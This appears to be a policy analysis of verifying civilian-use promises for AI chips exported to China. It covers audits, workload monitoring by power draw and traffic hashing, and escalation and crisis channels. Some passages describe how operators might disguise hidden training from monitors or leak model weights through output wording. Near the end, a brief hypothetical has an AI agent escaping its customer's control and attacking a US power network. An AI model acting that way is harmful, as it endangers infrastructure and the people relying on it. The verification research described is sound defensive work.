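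The change probably weakened the American position, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach new conditions each time a company applies for a licence. The United States still has some leverage over the UAE, since it can presumably withdraw a company's approval. Under the November rule on remote access, BIS may also consider new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion.

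The UAE had strong reasons to accept conditions. It makes no advanced AI chips, relies on American weapons and is building a 5-gigawatt AI campus with American partners. G42 had already removed Chinese equipment and sold its Chinese investments to reassure Washington. In April 2024 it agreed a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft, backed by an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* presents these "interlocking commitments" as a reason for American regulators to trust the country.

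China is in a different position from the UAE. It has its own chip makers, has already held back purchases of the H200, and objects to American tracking. American companies run some of the data centres in the UAE and must obey American law there, whereas the operator in Guizhou is Chinese.

The UAE's promise is also easier to verify. American officials mainly want to keep Chinese companies away from the chips, which requires checking who the users are. The officials are not trying to keep the chips from the UAE's own armed forces, and the July notice also made it easier to export military equipment there. Even if G42's framework works, it will not show that anyone can distinguish civilian from military uses.

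### Who could audit inside China

The January rule on H200 sales binds the exporter, so BIS cannot use it to order a cloud company in Guizhou to show its records. China's Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids the company to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official permission. If the company sent BIS a customer's login records without that permission, it could break Chinese law, even if American conditions required it to send them.

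Even research into who owns a company can be dangerous. In March 2023 Chinese police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five Chinese employees. Later that year China extended its anti-espionage law to cover any documents and data that concern national security. The law could easily apply to an auditor who asked whether a cloud customer worked for the navy.

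BIS officers could ask to examine records during the visits that China's commerce ministry already arranges, but those visits were designed for checking goods. Private American auditors could supply more staff, but they would need the same permission from China. Chinese accountants would speak the language, have local knowledge and have the legal right to work. But they would depend on the Chinese government for their licences, so Washington would have little reason to trust a clean report that it couldn't test.

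Financial auditing offers a precedent. For years China refused to let American regulators inspect the accounting firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. Under a 2020 US law, those companies faced removal from American stock exchanges. In August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement, and American inspectors then spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong reading audit files and interviewing staff. That December the US audit regulator announced it had obtained full access for the first time.

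China conceded because its companies had a lot to lose and because the request covered a defined set of files. A chip agreement could use the same method. Chinese accountants would collect the contracts, bills and logs, and the American members of a joint team would choose which customers to check and read the files in Hong Kong. Beijing would first have to authorise the release of those records under its own law.

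Cloud records would still be more sensitive than company accounts, because the customers may include police forces and ministries that are entitled to rent computing power. Beijing would probably insist on the right to withhold state secrets. If it withheld one customer's file, the inspectors could not treat this as proof of military use, but the agreement could require the operator to move that customer off the American chips.

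## Checking what the machines are running

If Beijing withheld a ministry's file as a state secret, American inspectors could still learn something about how the ministry had used its rented chips. An inspector can check a chip's power draw, its data exchanges with other chips and the software it runs without reading the customer's files.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four questions: whether the declared jobs ran as the operator described them, whether they complied with the rules, whether the same chips also ran anything undeclared, and whether the operator has other chips elsewhere. Location checks and intelligence deal with hidden chips. The methods below mainly test whether an operator's account of its known chips is accurate and complete.

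### Declaring jobs and re-running some of them

In this method the operator declares each job, saves enough data to repeat it, and lets an inspector repeat a random part. For a training job, the procedure could work like this:

1. The operator declares the program, the training data and the number of chips.
2. Every ten minutes, it saves a copy of the model's weights and sends the inspector a hash of it.
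3. After the job ends, the inspector picks some of the ten-minute stretches at random.
4. The operator loads the saved weights and data for those stretches into a secure computing cluster that both sides trust.
5. The cluster repeats the work and reports only whether the result matches the next saved copy.

Suppose a customer trains a model on 2,000 H200s for 30 days, or 4,320 ten-minute stretches. If the operator faked 10% of them to hide other work, re-running 20 at random would expose at least one about 88% of the time. Each stretch takes 333 chip-hours to repeat, so a trusted cluster of 128 similar chips would need about 52 hours for all 20. If only 1% were fake, the inspector would need about 300 checks, as in the search for missing chips, which would take the cluster about a month.

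Inference is cheaper to check, because each answer is a small job and an inspector can sample thousands of them.

Re-running a computation may not reproduce the original result exactly, even if the operator is honest. Chips round off numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If the inspector tolerates small differences, a dishonest operator gains a little room to hide something. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues point out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that inference is often exactly repeatable when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. In April 2026 DeepSeek published software designed to make its own large model repeatable.

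*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a finer-grained check. The operator declares the sequence of calculations, either before the job or as it runs, and a dedicated security processor recalculates random parts of the results. This would avoid moving the job to another cluster, but someone would have to build the processor and persuade both governments to trust it.

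Re-running a declared job shows that the job is real and how much computing it needs, but not whether the chips did anything else. An operator might also write code or choose data specifically to pass the re-run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem, so inspectors need further tests for that.

### Fingerprinting the traffic

An operator that runs a secret job usually has to get the results out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that would record a fingerprint of everything entering and leaving a cluster. It would work as follows:

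1. Every data cable between the cluster and the outside world runs through the gateway, and inspectors make sure there is no other connection.
2. The operator and the inspector each supply a device that generates random numbers. Each device commits to its number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
3. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet's label that could carry a hidden message, using the shared random numbers where it needs them. It then releases packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could also carry a message.
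4. A processor hashes the contents of the packets and sends the inspector only the hashes.
5. Optical splitters, which are passive pieces of glass that divide a beam of light, give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspector, and the inspector can confirm that nobody changed them.
6. Later, the inspector picks some hashes, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility for re-running.

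The inspector never sees the traffic. The hashes stop the operator from rewriting its records afterwards, as they would for a provider's daily logs. They also make false records harder to enter at the start, because each entry would have to match real traffic and pass a re-run.

So far the gateway is only a design. Cankaya and colleagues simulated packet processing in software at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

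Some hidden messages would still get through. The largest remaining gap is in the model's own answers, where the choice of wording can carry information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, with re-running in place, the leak would be about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, 10,000 H200s would need about 46 days. Fully repeatable software could bring the leak close to zero.

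These figures concern the theft of whole models, but the output of a model used for military purposes can be far smaller. A pair of map coordinates accurate to about ten metres takes only about 43 bits. The gateway would therefore be better at keeping a secretly trained model inside the building than at stopping someone from using it there and sending out brief results.

### Limiting the links between chips

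Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical instead of trying to detect them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything outside it. The slow links would hold up large training runs, in which many chips have to keep exchanging updates to the model's weights, but could still carry the text that chips send out when they answer questions.

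Suppose each group has an outside connection of one gigabit per second. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, so a full update at two bytes per weight is about 1.3 terabytes and would take three hours to send. Ten thousand such exchanges would take more than three years. The same connection could carry the group's answers. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens per second and each token came with 200 bytes of packaging, the group would need about 0.4 gigabits per second.

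The inspector needs to examine the cabling, seal it and return often enough to notice changes, but does not need a trusted chip or access to the operator's code or data.

Better training methods are weakening this approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. One of these projects synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. Other research cited in the review reduces the necessary bandwidth a hundredfold, which would cut the three-year example to 12 days. Inspectors could set a much lower limit, since the text of the answers takes up little space without the extra data sent with it, but they would have to keep revising the limit as methods improved.

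A group of 128 H200s is also useful by itself. It would need about two years to train DeepSeek-V3 from scratch, at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier. But according to research cited by Ansari, adapting a finished model to a new task typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it, so the group could adapt DeepSeek-V3 in about a week. A limit on links may therefore stop a customer from building a leading model but still allow a defence institute to adapt one.

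### Measuring power and current

Measured from outside a building, electricity use gives little more than a rough idea of how hard the chips are working. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a utility can see a steady 10-megawatt load but can't tell from its size whether it comes from AI. Meters inside the data centre reveal more, because power use follows a regular cycle during training and a more irregular pattern during inference. In each round of training, the chips calculate hard, then exchange results and adjust the weights, which usually takes less power.

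Four studies from 2026 tried to detect training from such patterns. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari used the power, temperature and activity readings that Nvidia chips already report. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson also used an H200 and hid training inside declared work. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a single meter for a whole facility.

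| Study | Measurement | Material | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings, once a second, on nine Nvidia models | 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy overall, 43–87% on the hardest disguised work | 3.06% of other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one H200, 10 million readings a second | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised five-second recordings | 97% accuracy on ordinary work | Included in the 97% |
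| Kimpson | Current probe on one H200, about 200,000 readings a second | 23.4 hours of recordings | All 188 hidden training episodes | One in 8.8 hours of declared work |
| Kimpson, Baker and Graham | Simulated facility meter, 20 readings a second | Simulated five-minute recordings | At least 96% of undisguised training | 1% of recordings |

The built-in readings are the cheapest to collect, but they come from equipment the operator controls. A cloud provider can use them to watch a customer, but, as Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge, a foreign inspector can't rely on them unless the hardware stops the operator from faking or replaying them. An outside probe avoids this problem because it belongs to the inspector, although someone has to install and guard it.

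Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training, which lowered detection but also slowed the training by 28% to 69%. They tested each disguise on a detector that had seen the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief drop in power when a model updates its weights raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. However, they wrote the rule after seeing the detector miss this training, and a real adversary would go on to try another disguise.

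In the facility simulation, the best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of training runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small tests, the disguised model also needed 93–267% more computing to reach the same quality. A meter that takes two readings a second would be enough. But the simulation assumed that the operator had no battery large enough to smooth out the building's demand. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could also set off the detector.

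### Hidden training on an H200

Kimpson's experiment comes closest to the conditions an inspector would face in Guizhou, because it used the right chip and started from the operator's declaration. Unlike most detectors, which are trained on examples of forbidden work, Kimpson's was trained only on permitted work and flagged everything else, so the inspector would not have to guess how the operator might cheat.

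The permitted work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. A coil around the chip's main supply cable recorded the current, and software reduced each five-second window to 25 measurements. It then scored how unusual each window looked compared with recordings of permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using separate recordings, at a level that flagged 5% of them. The software raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

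On the test day, Kimpson ran 192 bursts of training inside declared inference, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that were not cut short in the recordings, typically three seconds after the training began. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the burst started, so no new detection was needed. The monitor also flagged every window in which training and inference ran simultaneously as separate programs on the same chip, but Kimpson tested that arrangement only on recordings made while developing the method.

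The false-alarm rate is uncertain because the test included so little declared inference. Of the 8.8 hours of declared work, more than eight were idle time, when the only alarm occurred. Declared inference produced no alarms but lasted less than half an hour, so the true rate during inference could be as high as about six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean roughly 8,500 an hour across Alibaba's 75,000 approved H200s. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips and investigate only persistent patterns.

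The recordings of permitted work are the weak point. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97% of the idle period, an obvious failure that an inspector would fix. It is more dangerous if the operator trains a model while the inspector is recording "permitted" work, because the monitor may then classify training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors therefore need to control what runs during the recordings and later test the alarm by running some training themselves. The test training should resemble what an operator might hide, because one spoiled monitor still detected ordinary training but missed a better-hidden kind.

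Recordings also have to cover several days. In a small side test, a set of recordings from one session flagged 29% of the same kind of inference run on other days.

An alarm means only that the chip ran something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during ordinary non-AI computing, which Kimpson had not declared. The monitor would suit a data centre that runs a handful of models all year, but it would be much less suitable for a general cloud provider, because customers start new programs every day and inspectors would need a recording of each type. The experiment used only one chip and a model with 168 million weights, about a four-thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V3.

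### How much work an energy reading can hide

A different use of power readings is to add up the energy and ask whether the declared jobs account for it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much extra work could escape notice. Leaving aside cooling and other overheads, the largest hidden share of a machine's capacity is

declared share × (highest energy cost − lowest energy cost) / energy cost of hidden work

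Suppose declared jobs use 50% of the machine's capacity, and each declared operation could plausibly use between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy. The operator runs them at 1.0 but lets the inspector believe they use 1.4. If each hidden operation uses 0.8 units, the spare energy is enough for hidden work that takes up 0.5 × (1.4 − 1.0) / 0.8, or 25%, of the machine's capacity.

The range is wide because the energy cost depends on the number format, the chip's voltage, where the data sit in memory and the values being processed. Measurements on Nvidia's A100, an older chip, gave a worst case of 1.16, meaning the reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the declared capacity. Hidden work can exceed the declared capacity because it can use a faster number format. The 116% figure is a cautious upper limit, but one deliberately deceptive schedule hid at least 41%.

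The hidden share fell sharply, to 5.9%, when the inspector could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions and impose other restrictions. For 10,000 chips, that is still equivalent to 590 running at full speed, so an energy account could easily miss a small military customer, as could a count of chip-hours.

### Secure hardware on the chip

An inspector could have a chip identify its own software instead of measuring the chip from outside. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its basic control software. It then hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash with its secret key. The inspector compares the signed hash with the hash of the declared program.

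Much of this already exists. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100, from the same generation as the H200, can sign such reports with keys installed at the factory. Nvidia built these features mainly to protect cloud customers' data from other users and from the cloud company. The research organisation RAND, in a report quoted by Ansari, warns that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The operator in Guizhou could attempt such an attack, because it owns the chip and can take it to a laboratory.

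Ansari argues that inspectors mainly need to discover tampering afterwards, so the hardware does not have to be impossible to break. Ordinary companies would mostly attack the software. A government could open chips and alter their circuits, but altering thousands would be very expensive. That expense is more reassuring for an agreement on large training runs than for a civilian-use promise, where a government might need to alter only a few chips.

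Some designs would add a separate security processor in a tamper-resistant case. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one that issues receipts showing which data a chip processed and how. It could combine thousands of receipts into one statement, for example that a certain model was trained on a certain data set. If doubts remained, an inspector could look at the data in a supervised room and take away only what they remembered. One open problem is that supposed training data might contain the results of other, uncounted computing. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

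### Equipment that both sides trust

Each method needs some equipment that neither government can secretly control. The inspector has to trust its readings, and the operator has to trust that it does not leak secrets. A power meter is fairly easy to agree on because engineers can understand how every part of it works. The two governments could order twenty identical meters, let each side choose five to take apart, and install the rest under joint seals.

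A modern processor is much harder to check. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to check chips during design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique was enough against a highly capable adversary. The United States would not trust a security processor from Huawei, and China has already raised concerns about possible backdoors in Nvidia's chips. A processor from a neutral country might be more acceptable, but each side would suspect the other of interfering with the factory.

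The gateway design avoids the problem by letting each side supply and trust its own parts. A similar approach could work for the secure cluster. It could contain the same type of chip as the data centre, and both governments could control every cable leaving the room. Neither would then have to trust that the chips were secure, because the chips would have no way to send secrets out of the room. The inspector would still need to check that the cluster's reported results were genuine.

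The precedent from nuclear arms control is discouraging. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on equipment to confirm certain properties of a nuclear weapon component while showing inspectors only a yes or no. They built prototypes, but the governments never put the system into use. Governments might agree more easily on equipment for inspecting AI data centres, since a data centre with only civilian customers holds fewer military secrets than a warhead.

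### What is ready now

Ansari sorts the 20 mechanisms into four groups: deployable now, near-term, requiring research, and speculative. The table applies those ratings to the methods above.

| Method | What both sides must be able to trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running declared training | A secure cluster and unaltered saved data | Requires research |
| Traffic fingerprints | No other connection, and each side's own devices | Not rated by Ansari; a design without a hardware test |
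| Limits on links | Sealed cabling | Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it |
| Power monitoring | A sealed meter | Deployable for rough readings, near-term for identifying AI |
| Built-in activity readings | The chip and its control software | Deployable with cooperative operators, near-term against cheating |
| Attestation | The manufacturer, the chip and its secret key | Near-term for commercial use, requires research against a government |
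| A separate security processor | The processor and its case | Requires research |

Ansari noted in an April 2026 review that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. The experiments later that year have begun to provide these rates, though mostly from single chips and simulations. They strengthen the case for trials in real data centres but don't yet justify relying on these detectors in an agreement.

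New chip features would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, then another four years before enough chips had them. By then China may make most of the AI chips it uses, and the United States would have no say in their design.

### Combining the methods

Baker and colleagues group possible checks into six layers: security features on the chip, devices that tap the network, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Ideally, a government could use any one layer alone to answer all four of their questions. It would then have several chances to notice a breach, even if one layer failed.

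Suppose two layers of verification each have a 50% chance of detecting a secret job. If they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. But if both rely on the same false list of chips, the second may add nothing. An inspector therefore gains more by combining a power meter with a whistleblower than by putting two meters on the same cable.

Inspectors can also combine the methods to make up for the weaknesses of each. In Guizhou, they could start with the declared jobs, use traffic hashes to stop the operator from changing its account later, and re-run a sample to learn how much energy the jobs should use. The power meters would then show whether the site had used much more energy than that. Staff interviews could begin immediately, while engineers tested the other methods.

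Verification might be intrusive in its early stages. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would at first distinguish training from inference, with continuing physical access to the chips until secure hardware was ready. The draft bans groups of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips outside monitored buildings, so the military laboratory that wanted 16 H100s would have been just within the limit.

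Baker and colleagues suggest that good checks on exported chips could replace some blanket bans, allowing American companies to sell more without giving up security goals. That is plausible if the goal is to prevent huge training runs. But they designed their six layers of checks for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and they warn that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Even if all six layers worked, the checks would be a weak basis for selling chips under a promise of purely civilian use.

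### Parcels and ammunition

Suppose two customers each rent 64 H200s in Guizhou. One is a parcel company planning lorry routes from 12 warehouses to 900 shops, and the other is a military supply office planning routes from 12 depots to 900 army positions. Both adapt the same open-weight model for five days, using the same amount of data, and then ask it 20,000 questions a day.

The physical checks may find no useful difference between them:

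| Check | Parcel company | Military supply office |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running | The result matches the declaration | The result matches the declaration |
| Traffic hashes | The data match the hashes | The data match the hashes |
| Power and current | Five days of training, then inference | Five days of training, then inference |
| Attestation | The declared program is running | The declared program is running |
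| Limits on links | The job fits in one group of chips | The job fits in one group of chips |

The two sets of weights will have different hashes, but a hash doesn't reveal what a model is for. The numbers in a calculation also affect power use slightly, but none of the four detection experiments tried to use this to infer the subject of a customer's work. There is no obvious reason why calculations about ammunition would produce a different power pattern from calculations about shoes.

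The military office can truthfully declare its work as "route planning", and every technical check will confirm the declaration.

Evidence to distinguish the two has to come from the content of the job or the people behind it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists several checks on content, including reviewing training data, monitoring questions and answers, and limiting chips to approved models. A program inside the secure cluster could search both customers' training files for ammunition types, military units or depot locations and report only whether it found any. But a customer could replace the names with numbers, and "move 40 units of item 7 to point 312" could describe either business. Limiting the chips to approved models would not help, because both customers start with the same model.

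The identity of the user is harder to remove. Inspectors could look for:

- a contract or tender in which the army buys route-planning software;
- payments from a military budget to the company that rents the chips;
- the list that connects "point 312" to a real place;
- the people or computer systems that receive the finished routes;
- an employee who knows which lorries follow them.

Suppose inspectors think there is a 5% chance that a customer does military work. A power reading that is equally likely for military and civilian customers leaves the estimate at 5%. A tender naming the customer's parent company might be 20 times as likely if the customer does military work, which would raise the estimate to about 51%. If a search of the training data then found ammunition categories, and this was 10 times as likely for a military customer, the estimate would reach about 91%, assuming the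 two clues are independent.

Even then, whether there is a breach depends on how the promise is worded. The draft clause in the section on wording does not make supply planning a banned purpose, so the inspectors would have to prove that the user was a listed military organisation. If the parcel company also carried food for the army and planned all its routes with one model, the inspectors might disagree about whether the army was using the chips.

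The technical checks would still help after a clue appeared. Suppose the army publishes its tender in June, and the inspectors want to examine a job from March. With traffic hashes and saved weights from that month, they could identify the job and ask to search its data in the secure cluster. The operator might refuse to hand over the data, but if it substituted a file of parcel deliveries, the inspectors would see that the hashes didn't match.

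## Suspected breaches and the risk of escalation

Suppose the power monitor on a rack in Guizhou raises an alarm a few weeks after the Chinese army advertises for route-planning software. American officials have to decide how likely it is that the operator has broken its promise, whom to ask about it, and what to do if the answer is unconvincing. The military customer may finish its work while they wait, but if they accuse an honest company, Beijing may send the inspectors home or restrict rare earths again, escalating the matter into a dispute between two nuclear-armed governments.

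### What an alarm means

Suppose inspectors test 1,000 sites with a method that catches 90% of cheats and gives a false alarm at 5% of honest sites. Whether an alarm is probably right depends on how common cheating is:

| | If 10% of sites cheat | If 1% of sites cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating sites | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 45 | About 50 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 67% | 15% |

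In the second case most alarms come from honest sites, simply because there are so many more of them.

Nobody knows the true share of cheats, and the two governments would probably estimate it differently. If Washington assumes 30%, because it has seen so much smuggling, and Beijing assumes 1%, Washington should think an alarm is 89% likely to be right and Beijing should think it is 15% likely. Each could believe in good faith that the other was being unreasonable.

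An alarm is much more convincing if a second, independent test also raises one. If the second test is as accurate as the first, two alarms together correctly indicate cheating 97% of the time when 10% of sites cheat, and 77% of the time when 1% do. But frequent testing creates more false alarms. An honest site given one such test every quarter has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so an agreement needs a routine way to resolve them.

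Officials should be more certain before making a public accusation than before asking a question. If a false accusation would do four times as much harm as staying quiet about a real breach, they should make the accusation only when they are at least 80% sure. In the example where 10% of sites cheat, it takes two unrelated alarms to pass that threshold.

The United States has wrongly accused China before. In the summer of 1993, American officials believed that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese cargo ship, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship, which waited near the Gulf for about three weeks while the governments argued. Saudi inspectors, with American advisers, then searched it in the port of Dammam and found none of the chemicals. The US government said it had acted in good faith and did not apologise. Chinese officials have since been able to cite the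 case when disputing American intelligence claims.

### From a private question to sanctions

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission, a small body of officials from both sides who met in private to discuss complaints about the arms agreements signed that year. Soviet delegates objected, for example, to shelters that American crews had put over missile silos during construction work, because the shelters blocked the view from satellites. The Americans said the shelters kept out the weather, but eventually made them smaller without either government having to admit a breach.

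The joint team in the draft clause on chips could play the same part. It might respond to a suspicion in five steps:

| Step | What triggers it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private query to the operator and its government | An alarm that persists, or a count that does not match the declaration | The operator learns that it is under suspicion and hides the evidence |
| Request for more data | No answer within 14 days, or an answer that conflicts with the records | The request gives away an intelligence source, or looks like a hunt for commercial secrets |
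| Visit | Two unrelated pieces of evidence, or a refusal to supply the data | The operator stages the site, or has already moved the work |
| Suspended deliveries | A refused visit, or a discrepancy that the operator cannot explain in 30 days | Honest customers lose supplies, and Beijing either retaliates or does not mind |
| Wider measures, such as blacklisting, public accusation or leaving the agreement | A confirmed breach that the government ordered or will not correct | Inspections end, and each side assumes the worst about the other |

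Before it sends the query, the team should secure its evidence by collecting hashes and camera recordings as it would in any other week. It could also add the building to its next list of random visits, so that the operator cannot tell whether the team suspects a breach.

The query should go to the Chinese government as well as the operator, because Beijing may not know what a cloud company's customers are doing. A ministry that hears about the problem privately can close the account and treat this as its own enforcement, which would be much harder after an American press conference.

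On this timetable, deliveries would stop about two months after the alarm. That is soon enough to interrupt a training run on 750 diverted H200s, which would need about four months to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. But the army supply office in the earlier example adapted its model in only five days, and the team could punish a breach that short only after it had happened. The team should be free to skip steps when the evidence is strong, such as when several hundred chips are missing.

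Deadlines matter because a party that is cheating can use the procedure to gain time. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. The Soviet government said that this one was for tracking objects in space. The treaty's commission discussed it for years, the American government accused the Soviets in public, and members of Congress visited the site in 1987. The Soviet foreign minister did not admit the violation until October 1989. By then the American government was refusing to conclude a treaty on long-range weapons until the radar was taken down.

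The parties took six years to agree on what the radar was, even though it was a huge building that satellites could photograph every week. They would find it harder to agree on what a cloud account was being used for.

### How talks can calm a dispute or inflame it

A compliance dispute escalates when each side answers the other's move with a stronger one. A complaint about chips might lead to a suspension of deliveries and then to controls on mineral exports. If the dispute coincided with a crisis over Taiwan, each side might also see the other's military moves as more threatening.

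Regular talks should make misreading less likely. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume it has none and is racing ahead. He does not expect officials to trust what they hear, but an American who asks Chinese engineers how they test for a particular danger can often tell whether they have thought seriously about it. Talks also give officials someone to call, and time to agree on what words such as "incident" mean before they need them.

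The same talks can do harm. A reassured government may watch less carefully, and one that wants time can stall by offering another meeting, as Moscow did over the radar. A broken promise can leave relations worse than no promise would have, because the victim has proof of bad faith and the accused has to defend itself in public. Chinese officers have also long objected that safety arrangements encourage American ships and aircraft to take more risks near China's coast.

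### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about half a day to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June. It was a teleprinter line, not a telephone, and operators at both ends tested it every hour.

The hotline proved useful in the Six-Day War of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that carrier aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet warships were following the American fleet, so Moscow had some means of checking this. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria. The hotline conveyed the threat more quickly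 and clearly but did not lessen it, and Washington moved its fleet closer.

In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used the Moscow–Washington hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited Soviet troops, and Carter called this false on television. Either side can lie over a hotline. It helps most when both sides want to avoid a clash and the receiver can check the message against other evidence.

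The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with the narrower danger of harassment between Soviet and American warships. This had gone on for years, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review incidents, usually without publicity.

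American naval officials reported fewer serious incidents after the agreement. It needed no inspectors, because the crew of the ship that suffered a breach saw it happen and could film it. Both navies also ran the same risk of losing a ship. But the rules did not settle disputes about where ships could go. In February 1988, two Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed.

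### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have copied much of this. They signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998, set up a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008 and agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015. The record in crises is poor:

- In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed on the island, where China held them for 11 days. For hours after the collision, American officials could not get their Chinese counterparts to take a call.
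- In August 2022 China cancelled several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.
- In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his counterpart straight afterwards, and China declined.

Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the hotlines had rung in empty rooms for hours. The equipment probably worked, but Chinese officers may lack authority to say anything until the Communist Party's leaders have agreed on a position. Refusing a call is also a way to show anger. The balloon and the Taiwan visit suggest that Beijing treats contact partly as a reward and withdraws it when relations are bad, which is when Washington wants it most.

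The record is biased, though, because calls that quietly prevent trouble rarely make the news. In one successful case that did become public, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reached General Li Zuocheng by telephone in October 2020 and again in January 2021. He called because intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack.

The two militaries have met often in recent weeks. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that their crisis communications working group met in Washington on 2–3 November, led by a Pentagon director for China and a Chinese senior colonel. They discussed additional channels for managing a crisis. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) quotes a Chinese spokesman as saying the aim was to avoid "misunderstanding and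 miscalculation". Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) describes how naval officers then met in Shanghai on 18–20 November to review the past year under the encounter rules. Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen at the same time.

The planned memorandum on crisis communications has gone more slowly. Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reports that the militaries agreed in September to sign it "as soon as possible". The Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that they were still negotiating in mid-November and that disagreements inside the American administration were holding up the work, so China is evidently not the only source of delay.

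China's behaviour in 2022 and 2023 is better evidence of what it would do in a crisis than these working-level meetings, which have taken place in a calm period. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", and that may be right.

### Using the 2026 incident channel

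According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants either government to be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its own models. Public statements do not explain what would happen after a warning. The Cold War cases suggest where such a channel could be useful.

Suppose an AI agent running in Guizhou starts attacking an American power company's network. A Chinese official calls to say that a customer has lost control of the agent and that the operator will cut it off within the hour. The Americans can check this by watching whether the attack stops. It is the same kind of message as Johnson's about the aircraft. If the official instead says that a cloud customer has no military connections, the Americans have nothing to check the claim against, and the call is hardly better evidence than the original certificate.

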